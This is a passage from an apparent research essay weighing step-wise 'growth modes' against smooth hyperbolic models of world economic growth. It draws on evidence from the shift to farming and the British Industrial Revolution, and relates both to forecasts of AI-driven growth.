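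Hanson has more recently concentrated on falling world fertility and cultural drift, according to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, but other writers still apply the three-mode pattern to AI. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* infers from this pattern that a fourth age would eventually bring sustained double-digit growth, with output doubling over years instead of weeks. At 10 per cent a year, output would double about every seven years, which is close to the doubling time of the current industrial mode in Hanson's preferred fit.

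## Tests of separate steps against a smooth curve

Step models and smooth-curve models both reproduce very slow growth in the Stone Age and fast growth today, because researchers fitted them to that contrast. For the farming era, step models predict a roughly constant growth rate from the time farming was established until shortly before industrialization, whereas models in which a single feedback drove the whole acceleration predict that the rate rose severalfold over the same millennia.

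The table compares Roodman's preferred curve, without its random shocks, with Hanson's preferred sequence of modes. The two prediction columns give yearly growth at the start of each period. The next column gives average growth over the period in Roodman's series, and the last shows how far that average could shift if the two output figures used to calculate it were at opposite ends of HYDE's error bands.

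| Period | Smooth curve | Steps | Estimated growth | Range with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3000–2000 BC | 0.04% | 0.07% | 0.07% | −0.15% to 0.30% |
| AD 1–1000 | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.04% | −0.07% to 0.22% |
| AD 1000–1500 | 0.20% | 0.08% | 0.17% | 0.02% to 0.34% |

Both predictions fall inside the range in every row. They differ most in the last row, by about 0.13 percentage points, but the range there spans 0.32 points. The ranges are probably somewhat too wide, since an author who sets one date too high is likely to set neighbouring dates too high. Even so, the figures are too rough to distinguish between the models.

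The first millennium AD fits the smooth curve less well than the table suggests, because the curve also predicts that growth should have sped up during the period. If Roodman's curve starts from his output figure for AD 1 and runs without shocks, it reaches infinity around 1120. To match his figure for 1000, it would have to start from a world of about 65 million people. That is within HYDE's range, but McEvedy and Jones's 170 million is already a low estimate. A defender of the curve therefore has to attribute the shortfall in growth to a long run of bad luck, which Roodman's random shocks do permit.

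### Garfinkel's case

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020), Ben Garfinkel reviewed the estimates behind the smooth curve and newer archaeological series. He found almost no evidence in them that the modern speed-up continues an older trend. He also distrusts the data themselves. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

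He then took the figures at face value and fitted the equation growth rate = a × P^B to the years up to 1700, where P is population and B is the scale effect. The confidence interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. World population rose roughly 150-fold between 10,000 BC and 1700, so the growth rate would have fallen by nearly two-thirds if B were −0.2 and risen twelvefold if B were 0.5. The regression is compatible with both outcomes, and also with a constant growth rate.

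When Garfinkel added later figures one at a time, B became clearly positive only around 1750. Giving long intervals more weight made B clearly positive for most of the record, but that result depended on a single interval, 10,000 to 5000 BC, which includes the beginnings of farming. Without that interval, B was again indistinguishable from zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution. Including the industrial era doesn't help to decide between separate steps and a smooth curve because, as he points out, a history with no growth before 1700 and steady 2 per cent growth afterwards would also produce a positive B.

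Garfinkel's preferred alternative, irregular growth under a ceiling that rose from era to era, is less specific than Hanson's modes. Foragers who kept moving could not accumulate much capital. Farmers could, but they got most of their energy from plants, which they ate, burned or fed to animals. Garfinkel also notes that barriers unrelated to the size of an economy can hold growth down for decades. South Korea, for example, may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea for much of their history. All this makes ceilings plausible, but they are hard to test because almost any irregular series will fit under a ceiling of unspecified height.

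### Christiano on far-apart dates and prior odds

Paul Christiano thought the regression was a poor way to look for acceleration, so in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity* he compared widely separated dates instead. Suppose the world economy grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have expanded by a factor of 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000, over that time. Only about 13,000 people would have been alive in 10,000 BC. Nobody believes the population was that small, so growth must have sped up at some point between 10,000 BC and 1700.

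The arithmetic is sound, but the argument depends heavily on the figure for AD 1. Christiano calculated that if growth from then to 1500 was only twofold, the implied earlier rise shrinks to about 100-fold, which is far more believable. Population estimates show this more clearly. If there were 300 million people in AD 1, close to the average of the rival estimates, population only doubled by 1700. Extending that growth rate back 10,000 years gives about 5 million people in 10,000 BC, close to McEvedy and Jones's guess of 4 million. On those numbers, average growth need not have changed at all. Christiano had already granted that the data for AD 1 to 1500 might be too noisy to use, but added that discarding them also removes the slow growth of those centuries, which is some of the best evidence against the smooth curve.

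Part of the disagreement is about which periods of history should get the most weight. Christiano expects accelerations to arrive after some number of doublings, which would make periods of fast growth the most informative. Garfinkel's regressions weight history by data points or years. In Roodman's series, output grew by about a quarter in the five thousand years after 10,000 BC and doubled eight times between 1500 and 2019. Weighting by years gives the first period nearly ten times as much weight as the second, while weighting by doublings gives it almost none.

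Because the data are so weak, much depends on how plausible each model was beforehand. Christiano argues that the more adjustable parameters a model has, the lower the prior probability of any particular version of it should be. If each parameter could take ten distinguishable values, a curve with two parameters would have 100 possible versions, and a sequence of steps with five would have 100,000. If the two families start out equally likely, each version of the step model begins with a thousandth of the probability of each version of the curve. The best version of the step model must then make the data a thousand times more likely than the best curve does for the two to end up equally probable. Christiano had also tried splicing two unrelated curves onto simulated histories in which growth was smooth but noisy, and the splices looked fine even though he knew they were wrong.

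Garfinkel accepted that simplicity matters, but thought the accounts of economic historians, most of whom see a break around the Industrial Revolution, should count at least as much. He listed seven ways in which farming societies differed from industrial ones, including energy, transport, education and the near absence of organised research. Christiano argued that if seven separate things drive growth, they should change at different times and produce gradual acceleration, unless something made them change together. Garfinkel replied that, whatever the reason, they did change within the same few centuries, and that they probably triggered one another.

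Christiano also objected that steps fit the data after 1500 terribly, and those are the best data available. Garfinkel fairly answered that a transition lasting several centuries need not look like a clean switch from one exponential to another. American crops such as maize and potatoes also fed a surge in Old World population after 1500, a one-off event that could be mistaken for part of a trend. Counting parameters can't settle the dispute, because the penalty for extra parameters depends on how many values someone thought each could take beforehand.

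### Roodman on what counts as a test

Roodman objected that the important question is whether B exceeds 0, not whether it equals 1, and this changes what the regression to 1700 shows. The regression's interval for B firmly excludes Kremer's value of 1, but it extends to about 0.5, close to Roodman's own estimate of 0.55. Garfinkel agreed that he had mixed up the two questions. He proposed that, given accurate data from 5000 BC to 1700, the smooth curve should count as consistent with the record only if the estimate of B was not significantly below 0.5. His actual result is borderline by that test.

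Roodman's other complaint applies to nearly everyone who has written on the subject, Hanson included. Anyone can write population as

y = f(t) + e

where f(t) is a favourite curve and e is whatever is left over. Every curve then fits perfectly, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, because e absorbs the misses. The claim becomes testable only when its author says how e should behave, for instance that each error is independent of the last. An S-curve that levels off in 1950 while population keeps climbing leaves a string of errors all in the same direction, and that string is evidence against it. Roodman's own curve fails a check of this kind, but he could find that out only because he had specified his errors.

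Garfinkel assumed normally distributed errors, whereas in Roodman's model each shock feeds into later growth, so a better regression might change Garfinkel's interval. Given the data, he doubted that it would matter much. The two also had different aims. Garfinkel mainly wanted to test Kremer's explanation of the Industrial Revolution, so nearly all the relevant data came from the centuries before it. Roodman wanted to extrapolate, so he had no reason to leave out other periods.

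### Plots that straighten the record

Charts have probably persuaded more people than regressions have that growth followed a smooth curve, and one common chart design makes the curve seem to fit better than it does. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a popular blog essay, plots the doubling time of the world economy against the number of years before 2020, a date its author calls arbitrary. The points fall close to a straight line heading for the early twenty-first century. Roodman draws a similar chart of output against years until 2050, with both scales logarithmic, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like gentle waves.

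A logarithmic scale of years before some date gives the stretch from 10 to 100 years back as much room as the stretch from 100 to 1,000. As a result, steps that get shorter as they get faster fall close to a straight line. For example, an invented history could consist only of steps, with a doubling time of 230,000 years from two million years ago, 900 years from 5000 BC, and 20 years from 1800 to 2010. If each era is plotted as one point at its middle on a logarithmic scale of years before 2020, a straight line through the first two points predicts a doubling time of 17 years at the third. This is close to the actual 20, even though growth in this history never accelerated smoothly.

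The choice of end date also matters, but only for recent points. Changing it from 2020 to 2050 leaves 5000 BC almost where it was but moves 2010 from 10 years before the end to 40. An author can therefore bring the modern points closer to the line while barely moving the ancient ones. AI Impacts avoids this by plotting doubling time against the logarithm of output, which requires no end date. Slate Star Codex found a similar pattern with this method, so the choice of date does not create the downward trend. Errors in the ancient figures still affect this chart.

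Ron Nielsen uses a different transformation to argue that no takeoff ever happened. When B is exactly 1, population follows S = 1/(a − kt), where t is the year and a and k are constants. The reciprocal, 1/S = a − kt, is then a straight line sloping downwards. His *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015) finds such lines in the population estimates and concludes that the Industrial Revolution did not boost population growth.

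Nielsen is right that a hyperbola has no point at which slow growth turns into fast growth, and that people often imagine one. But plotting reciprocals shrinks the part of the record in dispute. The reciprocal of world population, measured in billions, is about 220 in 10,000 BC, 1 in the early nineteenth century and 0.13 today, so the industrial era takes up less than half of one per cent of the height of a chart covering all 12,000 years. Nielsen (2017), in *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research*, acknowledges that the method magnifies discrepancies where the original values are small. He starts that paper's reciprocal chart of world population in AD 1000, leaving out AD 1 because he assigns it to a separate transition.

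Closer views of recent centuries do make the modern era visible. But Nielsen needs three lines to cover the whole record, for 10,000–500 BC, AD 500–1200 and AD 1400–1950, with transitions between them. If the first line had continued, it would have reached infinity in about AD 103. On his figures, growth fell from 0.25 per cent a year in 500 BC to about 0.06 per cent in AD 500, which is hard to explain by one unchanging mechanism. Each extra line also adds constants and dates to adjust, so Christiano's penalty for parameters applies here too.

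Nielsen's results for Africa include something very like a takeoff. He fits one line until about 1870 and a line four times as steep afterwards. His constants imply that population growth then jumped from about 0.16 to 0.76 per cent a year. He calls this a shift from one hyperbola to another and denies that growth had ever been stagnant, but a nearly fivefold jump in the growth rate is the kind of break we would expect if growth accelerated in separate steps.

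### Room for another acceleration

Garfinkel thinks his findings give us less reason to expect a growth explosion than the smooth curve would, but he does not think they make one unlikely. He reasons that if the growth rate has already jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump should be above 50 per cent, depending on the prior. However, this estimate does not include when the jump would happen, so we can infer much less about this century from it than from a fitted hyperbola.

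Christiano concluded only "maybe, maybe not" from the record, but considered even that an important correction to the assumption that the future will resemble recent decades. Roodman found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and put significant weight on all of them being over. But he noted that giving even a small probability to the hyperbolic model noticeably raises the odds of extreme outcomes. Karnofsky acknowledged in Cold Takes that perfect data might show gradual acceleration in some periods and distinct modes in others. Garfinkel advised keeping "our seatbelts buckled" whichever view of economic history one prefers.

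## Archaeological evidence on the shift to farming

World population totals are too rough to show whether growth jumped when farming began or had been rising all along. Archaeologists can instead count physical remains region by region. Their evidence suggests that farming sped up growth in at least some places, but how much depends heavily on which foragers they compare the farmers with.

### From wild cereals to crops in the Near East

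The earliest known farming began in the Near East, where the shift from foraging took many thousands of years. People at Ohalo II, a camp beside the Sea of Galilee, gathered wild barley and wheat about 23,000 years ago. From about 15,000 years ago the Natufians, foragers in the Levant at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, lived in the same settlements for much of the year, harvesting wild cereals and hunting gazelle. Cultivation, the deliberate sowing and tending of plants, began about 11,500 years ago, but at first people sowed wild types.

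Domestication took longer because it is a genetic change. When wild wheat and barley ripen, their ears break apart and scatter the seed. A rare mutation keeps the grain on the ear, where people can harvest it, so the mutation spreads if they sow part of each harvest. Grain with this mutation became common at Near Eastern sites about 10,500 years ago and took another thousand years or more to displace the wild types. By about 9,000 years ago, many villages got most of their food from crops and herds. The shift from first cultivation to dependence on farming took around 2,500 years, or roughly a hundred generations.

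*Climate change, sea level rise, and the agricultural revolution* (2026) cites David Graeber and David Wengrow, who stress that different groups adopted parts of the farming way of life at different times and sometimes abandoned them.

Population in the region seems to have risen gradually too. *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* (Lima, Gayo and colleagues, 2024) uses counts of dated remains to trace population in eight regions of the world. In the Middle East, the rise began about 12,000 years ago, slightly before cultivation, and the main break in the series came about 10,440 years ago. In all eight regions, the main break came 1,600 to 2,700 years after the first signs of growth. One of the eight is Australia, where people remained foragers, so a break of this kind is not by itself a sign of farming.

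The change was faster where farming arrived from elsewhere. On the Japanese island of Kyushu, *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* dates a considerable shift in population growth to about 100 years after the earliest rice farming. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, modelled farmers and foragers competing for the same land in Kyushu, Denmark and eastern Iberia. Their best estimates put the starting ratio at about one farmer to seven foragers. In their simulations, even farmers who start at a tenth of the foragers' number usually outnumber them within about 400 years. They considered only cases in which the farmers survive, so the model can show how fast farmers took over but not how likely they were to.

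### Counts of radiocarbon dates

Living things absorb carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that decays at a known rate after they die. Laboratories measure how much remains in a charred seed or a bone and convert the result into probabilities for a range of calendar dates. Researchers add up these probabilities for thousands of samples from one region. If more people leave more hearths, bones and rubbish, the totals indicate when the population was larger or smaller, but not how many people there were.

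*The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) used 8,023 dates from 24 regions of central and northwestern Europe, and measured time in each region from the arrival of farming. The fitted curve for forager sites rises by about 0.012 per cent a year before farming, while the curve for farming sites rises by about 0.092 per cent a year, more than seven times as fast.

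Population grew fastest at the start, averaging 0.17 per cent a year for 420 years, enough to double. It then shrank by 0.024 per cent a year for about 840 years, a loss of nearly a fifth. Downey and colleagues put the decline in some regions, such as Britain, close to that of the Black Death, which killed 30 to 60 per cent of people. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* finds a similar pattern in the central Mediterranean, where population grew from 8,100 years ago, peaked about 600 years later, and then declined for around a thousand years.

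Several things besides population affect the number of radiocarbon dates. Older remains have had longer to decay or wash away, so a constant population would appear to grow. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2016) corrects for this with a standard formula, which implies that a constant population would leave about 2.4 times as much datable material from 6,000 years ago as from 13,000 years ago. Around 7,500 years ago, this apparent growth would be about 0.014 per cent a year. This could account for all the growth that Downey and colleagues found among European foragers, but only a small part of the growth among farmers.

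Archaeologists also date some periods more often than others. Southern Asia has many dates from between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago and none from before or after, which Lima and colleagues attribute to research interests and gaps in the database. They used only eight of the 17 regions, partly to avoid such problems. Downey and colleagues tried to limit the effect of heavily studied sites by counting all the dates from a site within 200 years as one occupation. Downey and colleagues also estimate that a farming settlement held two to eight times as many people as a forager camp, so counting sites understates the increase in population when farmers replaced foragers.

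Converting carbon-14 measurements into calendar dates also creates false peaks. Zahid and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of dates from a smoothly growing population and found that several of the sharp spikes in their real data were probably errors of this kind. *A New Approach to Radiocarbon Summarisation* (2025) proposes treating the samples as random events and looking for dates at which their rate changed, instead of simply adding up the dates.

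### Young people in cemeteries

Cemeteries provide evidence about birth rates. Bocquet-Appel (2008), in *Explaining the Neolithic Demographic Transition*, calculates the share of people who died before 20 among all skeletons of those who died at age five or older. He leaves out younger children because their bones are often missing. When women have more children, young people make up more of the living population and therefore more of the dead, so the share rises with the birth rate.

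In 133 cemeteries across the northern hemisphere, this share rises from about 20 per cent when farming arrives to 30 per cent a thousand years later. Bocquet-Appel converts this into an increase from 5.2 births per woman to about 7, which he calls the Neolithic demographic transition. The conversion is uncertain. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports his later estimate for the Levant, in which births per woman rise from 4.5 to 10.

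Growth also depends on the death rate, which the cemetery data do not measure. If the death rate had stayed the same while births rose steadily from 40 to 53 a year per thousand people, the population would have grown about 600-fold in that thousand years. Bocquet-Appel therefore infers that deaths rose almost as fast as births, and that life expectancy at birth fell from about 25 years to 18. For early farmers, he uses a growth rate he considers typical of pre-industrial populations, 0.1 to 0.2 per cent a year, rather than one calculated from the skeletons.

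A very small gap between births and deaths has a large effect on population size over such long periods. Zahid and colleagues calculate that, with death rates like those of modern foragers, 4.11 births per woman would produce growth of 0.04 per cent a year. Raising the figure to 4.15 would double the growth rate, but that difference in births is too small to detect from cemeteries.

Downey and colleagues repeated the analysis with 101 European cemeteries and again found more young people among the dead after farming arrived. The rise lasted about 720 years. The cemetery curve had a correlation of 0.86 with their radiocarbon curve. Two smoothed curves that rise at about the same time will correlate strongly whatever their cause, so this figure overstates how well each confirms the other. Still, bones and radiocarbon dates have different weaknesses, and both point to a burst of growth soon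 after European communities took up farming.

### Population sizes from DNA

Geneticists can look for past population growth using mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers. Mutations accumulate in it at a roughly known rate, so the differences between two people's mitochondrial DNA indicate when they last shared an ancestor in the female line. When a population grows, fewer female lines die out, and many surviving lines branch apart around the time the growth began.

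In 2011, Christopher Gignoux, Brenna Henn and Joanna Mountain used this method to look for population growth in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. They focused on lines that had arisen since the Ice Age, because earlier samples contained too few of them to show recent events. Hawks (2011), in *Growing genetic data suggest a two-phase model for prehistoric population expansions*, quotes their finding that West Africa's population grew sharply from about 4,600 years ago, around when farming began there. Lines typical of southern African foragers showed no growth in the past 20,000 years.

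The match is encouraging but imprecise, since the range for the West African date is 3,000 to 10,000 years ago and the study used only 425 people. Choosing young lineages that are common today may also bias the study toward finding recent growth. Hawks doubted the European result in particular, because later migrants may have brought many of the lineages now found in Europe.

Miller, Manica and Amos (2018), in *Global demographic history of human populations inferred from whole mitochondrial genomes*, analysed the mitochondrial genomes of 85 people from each of 20 populations and found no population increase that matched the arrival of farming. Most of the increases they found were much older, such as one about 14,000 years ago in southern Europe. *Major Population Expansion of East Asians Began before Neolithic Time* also finds population growth in East Asia from about 13,000 years ago.

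Populations may have started growing before they began farming. But Miller and colleagues warn that mitochondrial DNA may mutate too slowly to show growth as recent as farming, and that people's DNA carries traces of growth that happened wherever their ancestors lived at the time, which may not be where they live now. DNA from living people is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence on this question.

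### Whether farmers grew faster than foragers

Zahid and colleagues argue that farming made no difference to long-run population growth. They used 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging, and found that the population grew by 0.041 per cent a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, doubling about every 1,700 years. Farming populations in Europe grew at about the same rate, so Zahid and colleagues suggest that global climate or human biology determined the growth rate, rather than how people got their food.

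| Evidence | Growth per year without farming | Growth per year with farming |
|---|---|---|
| Radiocarbon dates in Europe, Downey and colleagues | 0.012% | 0.092% |
| Radiocarbon dates in North America and Europe, Zahid and colleagues | 0.041% | about 0.04% |
| Cemeteries, Bocquet-Appel | about 0% (assumed) | 0.1–0.2% (assumed) |

The comparison by Zahid and colleagues has several weaknesses. It compares farmers on one continent with foragers on another, instead of following one region through the shift to farming. Their European rate comes from a single curve that another team fitted to dates from 10,000 to 4,000 years ago. That period covers both foragers and farmers, so the curve could not show whether growth sped up from one to the other. People had also reached the Americas fairly recently when the Wyoming and Colorado series begins, and forager populations may grow unusually fast while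 they are filling new land. As a check, Zahid and colleagues cite similar growth in world population estimates from HYDE's compilers, but those draw on the same educated guesses as most other estimates.

Even so, their result may be compatible with the European boom. If population grows by 0.172 per cent a year for 420 years and then shrinks by 0.024 per cent a year for 840, it grows by an average of 0.041 per cent a year over the cycle, the same rate as in Wyoming and Colorado. Farming may have lifted population quickly to a higher level without making it grow much faster in the long run. That would fit Garfinkel's idea of a rising ceiling better than a growth mode with a steady rate. The 0.092 per cent in the table is higher than this average partly because it covers only farming sites, which became more numerous as forager sites disappeared.

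Forager populations also went through cycles. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* finds waves of growth lasting several centuries on all six inhabited continents between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago. Lima and colleagues report that growth in such expansions sped up as population rose, as it did between 1650 and 1970. This supports some feedback from population size to growth, but they fitted their equation only to periods they had selected as expansions. The equation also has a maximum growth rate, and crowding eventually slows growth, so it has no singularity.

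The result from Wyoming and Colorado also raises a problem for the usual account of growth modes. Over their whole history, forager populations must have grown far more slowly than 0.04 per cent a year. If they were already growing at that rate after the Ice Age, much of the acceleration happened without farming. A population growing at 0.04 per cent a year doubles in about 1,700 years, while Hanson's average doubling time for all foragers is 230,000 years, about 135 times as long.

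Hanson's roughly 250-fold speed-up compares the growth of farming populations with an average over two million years, which includes the ice ages and earlier human species. Farming populations grew between one and about seven times as fast as foragers who lived after the Ice Age. If today's economy sped up sevenfold, it would still take years to double, rather than weeks.

World population growth may also have responded late to farming. *Global population* puts it at 0.011 per cent a year from 10,000 to 4800 BC and 0.067 per cent from then until 800 BC, a sixfold increase that came thousands of years after the first cultivation. The early figures are too uncertain to date the increase precisely, but a delay is plausible because farmers were at first a small share of humanity. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* likewise argues that farming's potential for explosive growth is hard to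 detect until midway through the period since the Ice Age.

### Why people took up farming

The change in climate helps explain when farming began. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* describes how, after about 11,700 years ago, the climate became warmer, wetter and much less variable, with more carbon dioxide for plants. Farming is risky when the climate swings sharply within a lifetime, and people in several parts of the world began to farm in the millennia after the swings subsided.

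Another theory is that foragers had become too numerous to live on wild food. The genetic study of East Asia proposes this because population there seems to have grown before farming. Downey and colleagues object that European cemeteries show no such growth among foragers. But most of Europe received farming from elsewhere, so its foragers can't show what led people to invent it. Bocquet-Appel finds that in the Levant, where people did invent farming, births rose and hunting declined about 4,000 years before it began.

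Neither theory fully explains why people kept farming when it seems to have made them worse off. Early farmers were often shorter and less healthy than foragers, and they probably got no more food from an hour's work. Bocquet-Appel attributes the rise in deaths to crowded villages, dirty water and diseases caught from animals. But farming produces much more food per hectare, so farmers could come to outnumber foragers even if each of them lived less well.

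Settled life may also have raised the birth rate directly. Bocquet-Appel argues that a mother who carries her children less and eats more grain regains her energy, and so her fertility, sooner after a birth. He cites the Nunamiut of Alaska, whose birth rate rose steeply when they gave up a mobile life between 1950 and 1965. In data on 172 Native American peoples, he also found higher population densities among those who were more settled and grew more of their food. But density is a poor measure of fertility, since farmland supports more people whatever the birth rate. *Climate change, sea level rise, and the agricultural revolution* mentions the reverse theory, that parents came to prefer having more children over investing more in each, and took up farming as a result.

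### More people without higher living standards

Economic growth under farming came mostly from population growth, as expected in a Malthusian economy. The world economy was many times larger in 4000 BC than it had been 6,000 years earlier, but a villager probably lived no better than a forager had, and may have died younger.

The shift to farming is a precedent for faster growth in total output but, unlike the industrial transition, not for rising incomes, and the people who lived through it had little reason to see it as progress.

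## Economic history of the Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution was Britain's change from an economy of farms and workshops to one of machines, coal and factories. Historians usually date it to between 1760 and 1830. It is the only transition between growth modes with written records good enough to estimate output during the transition. In the 1960s, the best estimates showed growth rising suddenly around 1800. Historians now estimate that it rose more gradually, starting in the seventeenth century.

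### How the jump became a climb

Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the estimates that shaped the older view in *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959* (1962). For the nineteenth century, they added up wages and property income from censuses and tax records, then used a price index to remove inflation. For the eighteenth, they had to rely on proxies. In a review of the book, the economic historian Knick Harley explains that population supplied the main trend for farming and services, which made up nearly three-quarters of their index, while imports plus exports stood in for the industries that traded abroad. Growth in the index therefore sped up in the 1740s mainly because population growth did, and in the 1780s because trade growth did. Deane and Cole sometimes then explained growth by population and trade, which Harley finds close to circular. The index also conflicted with their other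 evidence. In their own study of textiles, output rose by only a third between 1770 and 1800, while their index of manufacturing more than doubled.

Harley and Nicholas Crafts, at first working separately, revised estimates of growth downwards in the 1980s. Earlier estimates were too high partly because of Walther Hoffmann's index of industrial output, which covered only 56 per cent of industry. Hoffmann scaled up every series to fill the gap, as Broadberry and van Leeuwen explain in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870* (2010). This nearly doubled the weight of cotton and iron, which grew much faster than the rest. Suppose cotton and iron make up 10 per cent of industry and grow tenfold while everything else doubles. Total output then grows 2.8-fold, but Hoffmann's method gives 3.4-fold. Deane and Cole had also exaggerated growth by using an unsuitable price index for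 the early nineteenth century.

The table is based on Crafts (2019), *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*. The older figures for the first three decades of the nineteenth century are based on Deane and Cole. TFP is total factor productivity, or output per unit of combined labour and capital.

| Period | Output growth per year, older | Output growth per year, current | TFP growth per year, older | TFP growth per year, current |
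|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | | 0.7% | | 0.15% |
| 1760–1800 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.16% |
| 1800–1830 | 2.7% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.19% |
| 1830–1856 (older: 1831–1860) | 2.5% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 0.46% |
| 1856–1873 | 2.2% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 1.34% |

In the older figures, output growth more than doubles after 1800 and productivity growth rises more than sixfold. In the current figures, output growth rises over more than a century, and productivity growth hardly changes until 1830.

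At least one revision made the Industrial Revolution look larger. Crafts notes in *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution* that Britain was already more industrial in the mid-eighteenth century than he and others had assumed. Fewer workers therefore moved into industry afterwards, so output per industrial worker must have grown faster than the 1980s revisions implied, though still more slowly than earlier writers had claimed.

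### Output since the Middle Ages

Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2015), in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870*, extended the estimates back to the thirteenth century. They calculated the output of farming, industry and services separately, then combined them according to each sector's share of the economy. For crops, they multiplied acreage by yield, using manor accounts for the medieval period, and inventories of dead farmers' goods and then farm accounts for later periods. For industry, they used evidence such as customs records for wool, taxes on tin and the number of working blast furnaces. They assumed that housing and domestic service grew in line with population, and inferred farm output between 1492 and 1553 from prices and wages.

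Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, gives the resulting yearly growth rates, for England up to 1700 and Great Britain afterwards.

| Period | Population | Output per person | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1350s–1400s | −1.06% | 0.76% | −0.30% |
| 1400s–1450s | −0.21% | 0.15% | −0.06% |
| 1450s–1500s | 0.25% | 0.15% | 0.40% |
| 1500s–1550s | 0.65% | −0.14% | 0.51% |
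| 1550s–1600s | 0.62% | 0.19% | 0.81% |
| 1600s–1650s | 0.51% | −0.10% | 0.41% |
| 1650s–1700 | −0.04% | 0.82% | 0.78% |
| 1700–1750s | 0.30% | 0.19% | 0.49% |
| 1750s–1800s | 0.77% | 0.44% | 1.21% |
| 1800s–1850s | 1.34% | 0.74% | 2.08% |

Income per person grew slightly faster after the Black Death and after 1650 than in the first half of the nineteenth century. But population was falling in both earlier periods, so each person had more land and equipment. After 1750, income per person rose while population grew faster than in any earlier period in the table.

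Total output, the quantity that defines a growth mode, shows the clearest acceleration. At the rates in the last three rows, it would double in roughly 140, 58 and 34 years. Growth was uneven before 1700, and output grew faster in the late sixteenth century than in the early eighteenth. Broadberry also stresses that Britain overtook its neighbours more because its economy rarely shrank than because it grew quickly. Italy and Spain also had periods of growth, but they lost much of what they gained.

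### When productivity began to grow

A plague can raise incomes without any improvement in technology, so *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates productivity from wages and population together. England's population halved between 1300 and 1450 and then recovered, while real wages rose and then fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels. This suggests that productivity had not grown, because otherwise the same number of people should have earned more. Later in the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, a sign that productivity was growing.

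Their simplest version of the method uses the equation

W = c × A / L^α

where W is the real wage, A is productivity, L is the number of workers and c is a constant. The exponent α measures how strongly extra workers on the same land push wages down. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated it by comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, on either side of the Black Death, and got 0.70. At that value, halving the population raises wages by 62 per cent, and they count only changes beyond this kind of effect as productivity.

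With a fuller model that includes capital, they find no productivity growth between 1250 and 1600, about 2 per cent a decade from then until 1800, and 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860. The estimate of zero growth is uncertain by about 1 per cent a decade either way. Kremer's population data imply growth of about 0.4 per cent a decade between 1200 and 1500, which is well inside that range. The English evidence therefore can't show whether productivity was constant or rising slowly, as the feedback between population and ideas would predict.

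The 1600 start date for growth is also uncertain. In the simple version of the model, the probability that growth began before 1640 is 60 per cent, rising to 73 per cent for before 1680, although the fuller versions favour 1600 more strongly. Bouscasse and colleagues chose in advance to date the second change to 1810. Their model allows the average growth rate to change only at set breaks, so its steps partly result from its design.

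The size of the later speed-up depends on how Bouscasse and colleagues treat land. Steam engines ran on coal, which takes far less land to produce than firewood or food for people and draught animals. They estimate that land's weight in production fell from 0.54 in 1760 to 0.29 in 1860. If they hold that weight constant, productivity growth after 1800 is 16 per cent a decade, against 3 per cent before, which looks much more like a break. Both calculations use the same rise in wages and population, but only the second counts the escape from the limits of land as productivity growth. Forecasts of total output should count it too, since it helped output grow.

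Broadberry's growth accounts use a different method and give a similar starting date for productivity growth. Total factor productivity (TFP) falls by 0.19 per cent a year between the 1450s and the 1640s, then rises by 0.49 per cent a year until the 1690s. The two methods share some population data, so they aren't fully independent. The economic historian Gregory Clark had estimated that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute part of the difference between his results and theirs to an error in the better-known version of his series.

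On present evidence, sustained productivity growth began in England in the first half of the seventeenth century. Total output grew faster after 1750, but growth in total factor productivity rose clearly only after 1830. Growth may have accelerated gradually or in several small steps. The data aren't good enough to tell which, but they count against a single jump around 1800.

### What people at the time could see

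Few contemporaries recognised that a new era of growth had begun. Mokyr (2017), in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, notes that most classical economists who thought specialisation drove growth expected the economy to settle into a stationary state. This was a reasonable inference from the past, since the gains from trade and specialisation do run out. The French philosopher Condorcet was an exception. His essay on human progress, published posthumously in 1795, contrasts Europe's inventiveness with the slow, routine improvements he attributed to older civilisations.

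People saw little sign of a transformation in their daily lives. Broadberry's table implies that income per person rose by about 4.5 per cent a decade in the late eighteenth century. English builders' real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, even though productivity was growing. Friedrich Engels later blamed capitalists for taking the gains, while Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the wage stagnation mainly to rapid population growth.

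Steam power had little effect on economy-wide productivity growth for decades. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but Crafts estimates that steam added less than 0.02 percentage points to annual productivity growth between 1760 and 1830. The new technologies affected only a small part of the economy, and engineers took decades to make steam engines cheap and efficient enough for wide use. Total factor productivity growth reached its nineteenth-century peak between 1856 and 1873, about a century after Watt's patent.

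If AI follows the same course, its early effect on national output will be a poor guide to its eventual importance. But this history is also a precedent for a slow takeoff, because the most famous technology of the Industrial Revolution took several generations to have its full effect.

### Episodes of growth that faded

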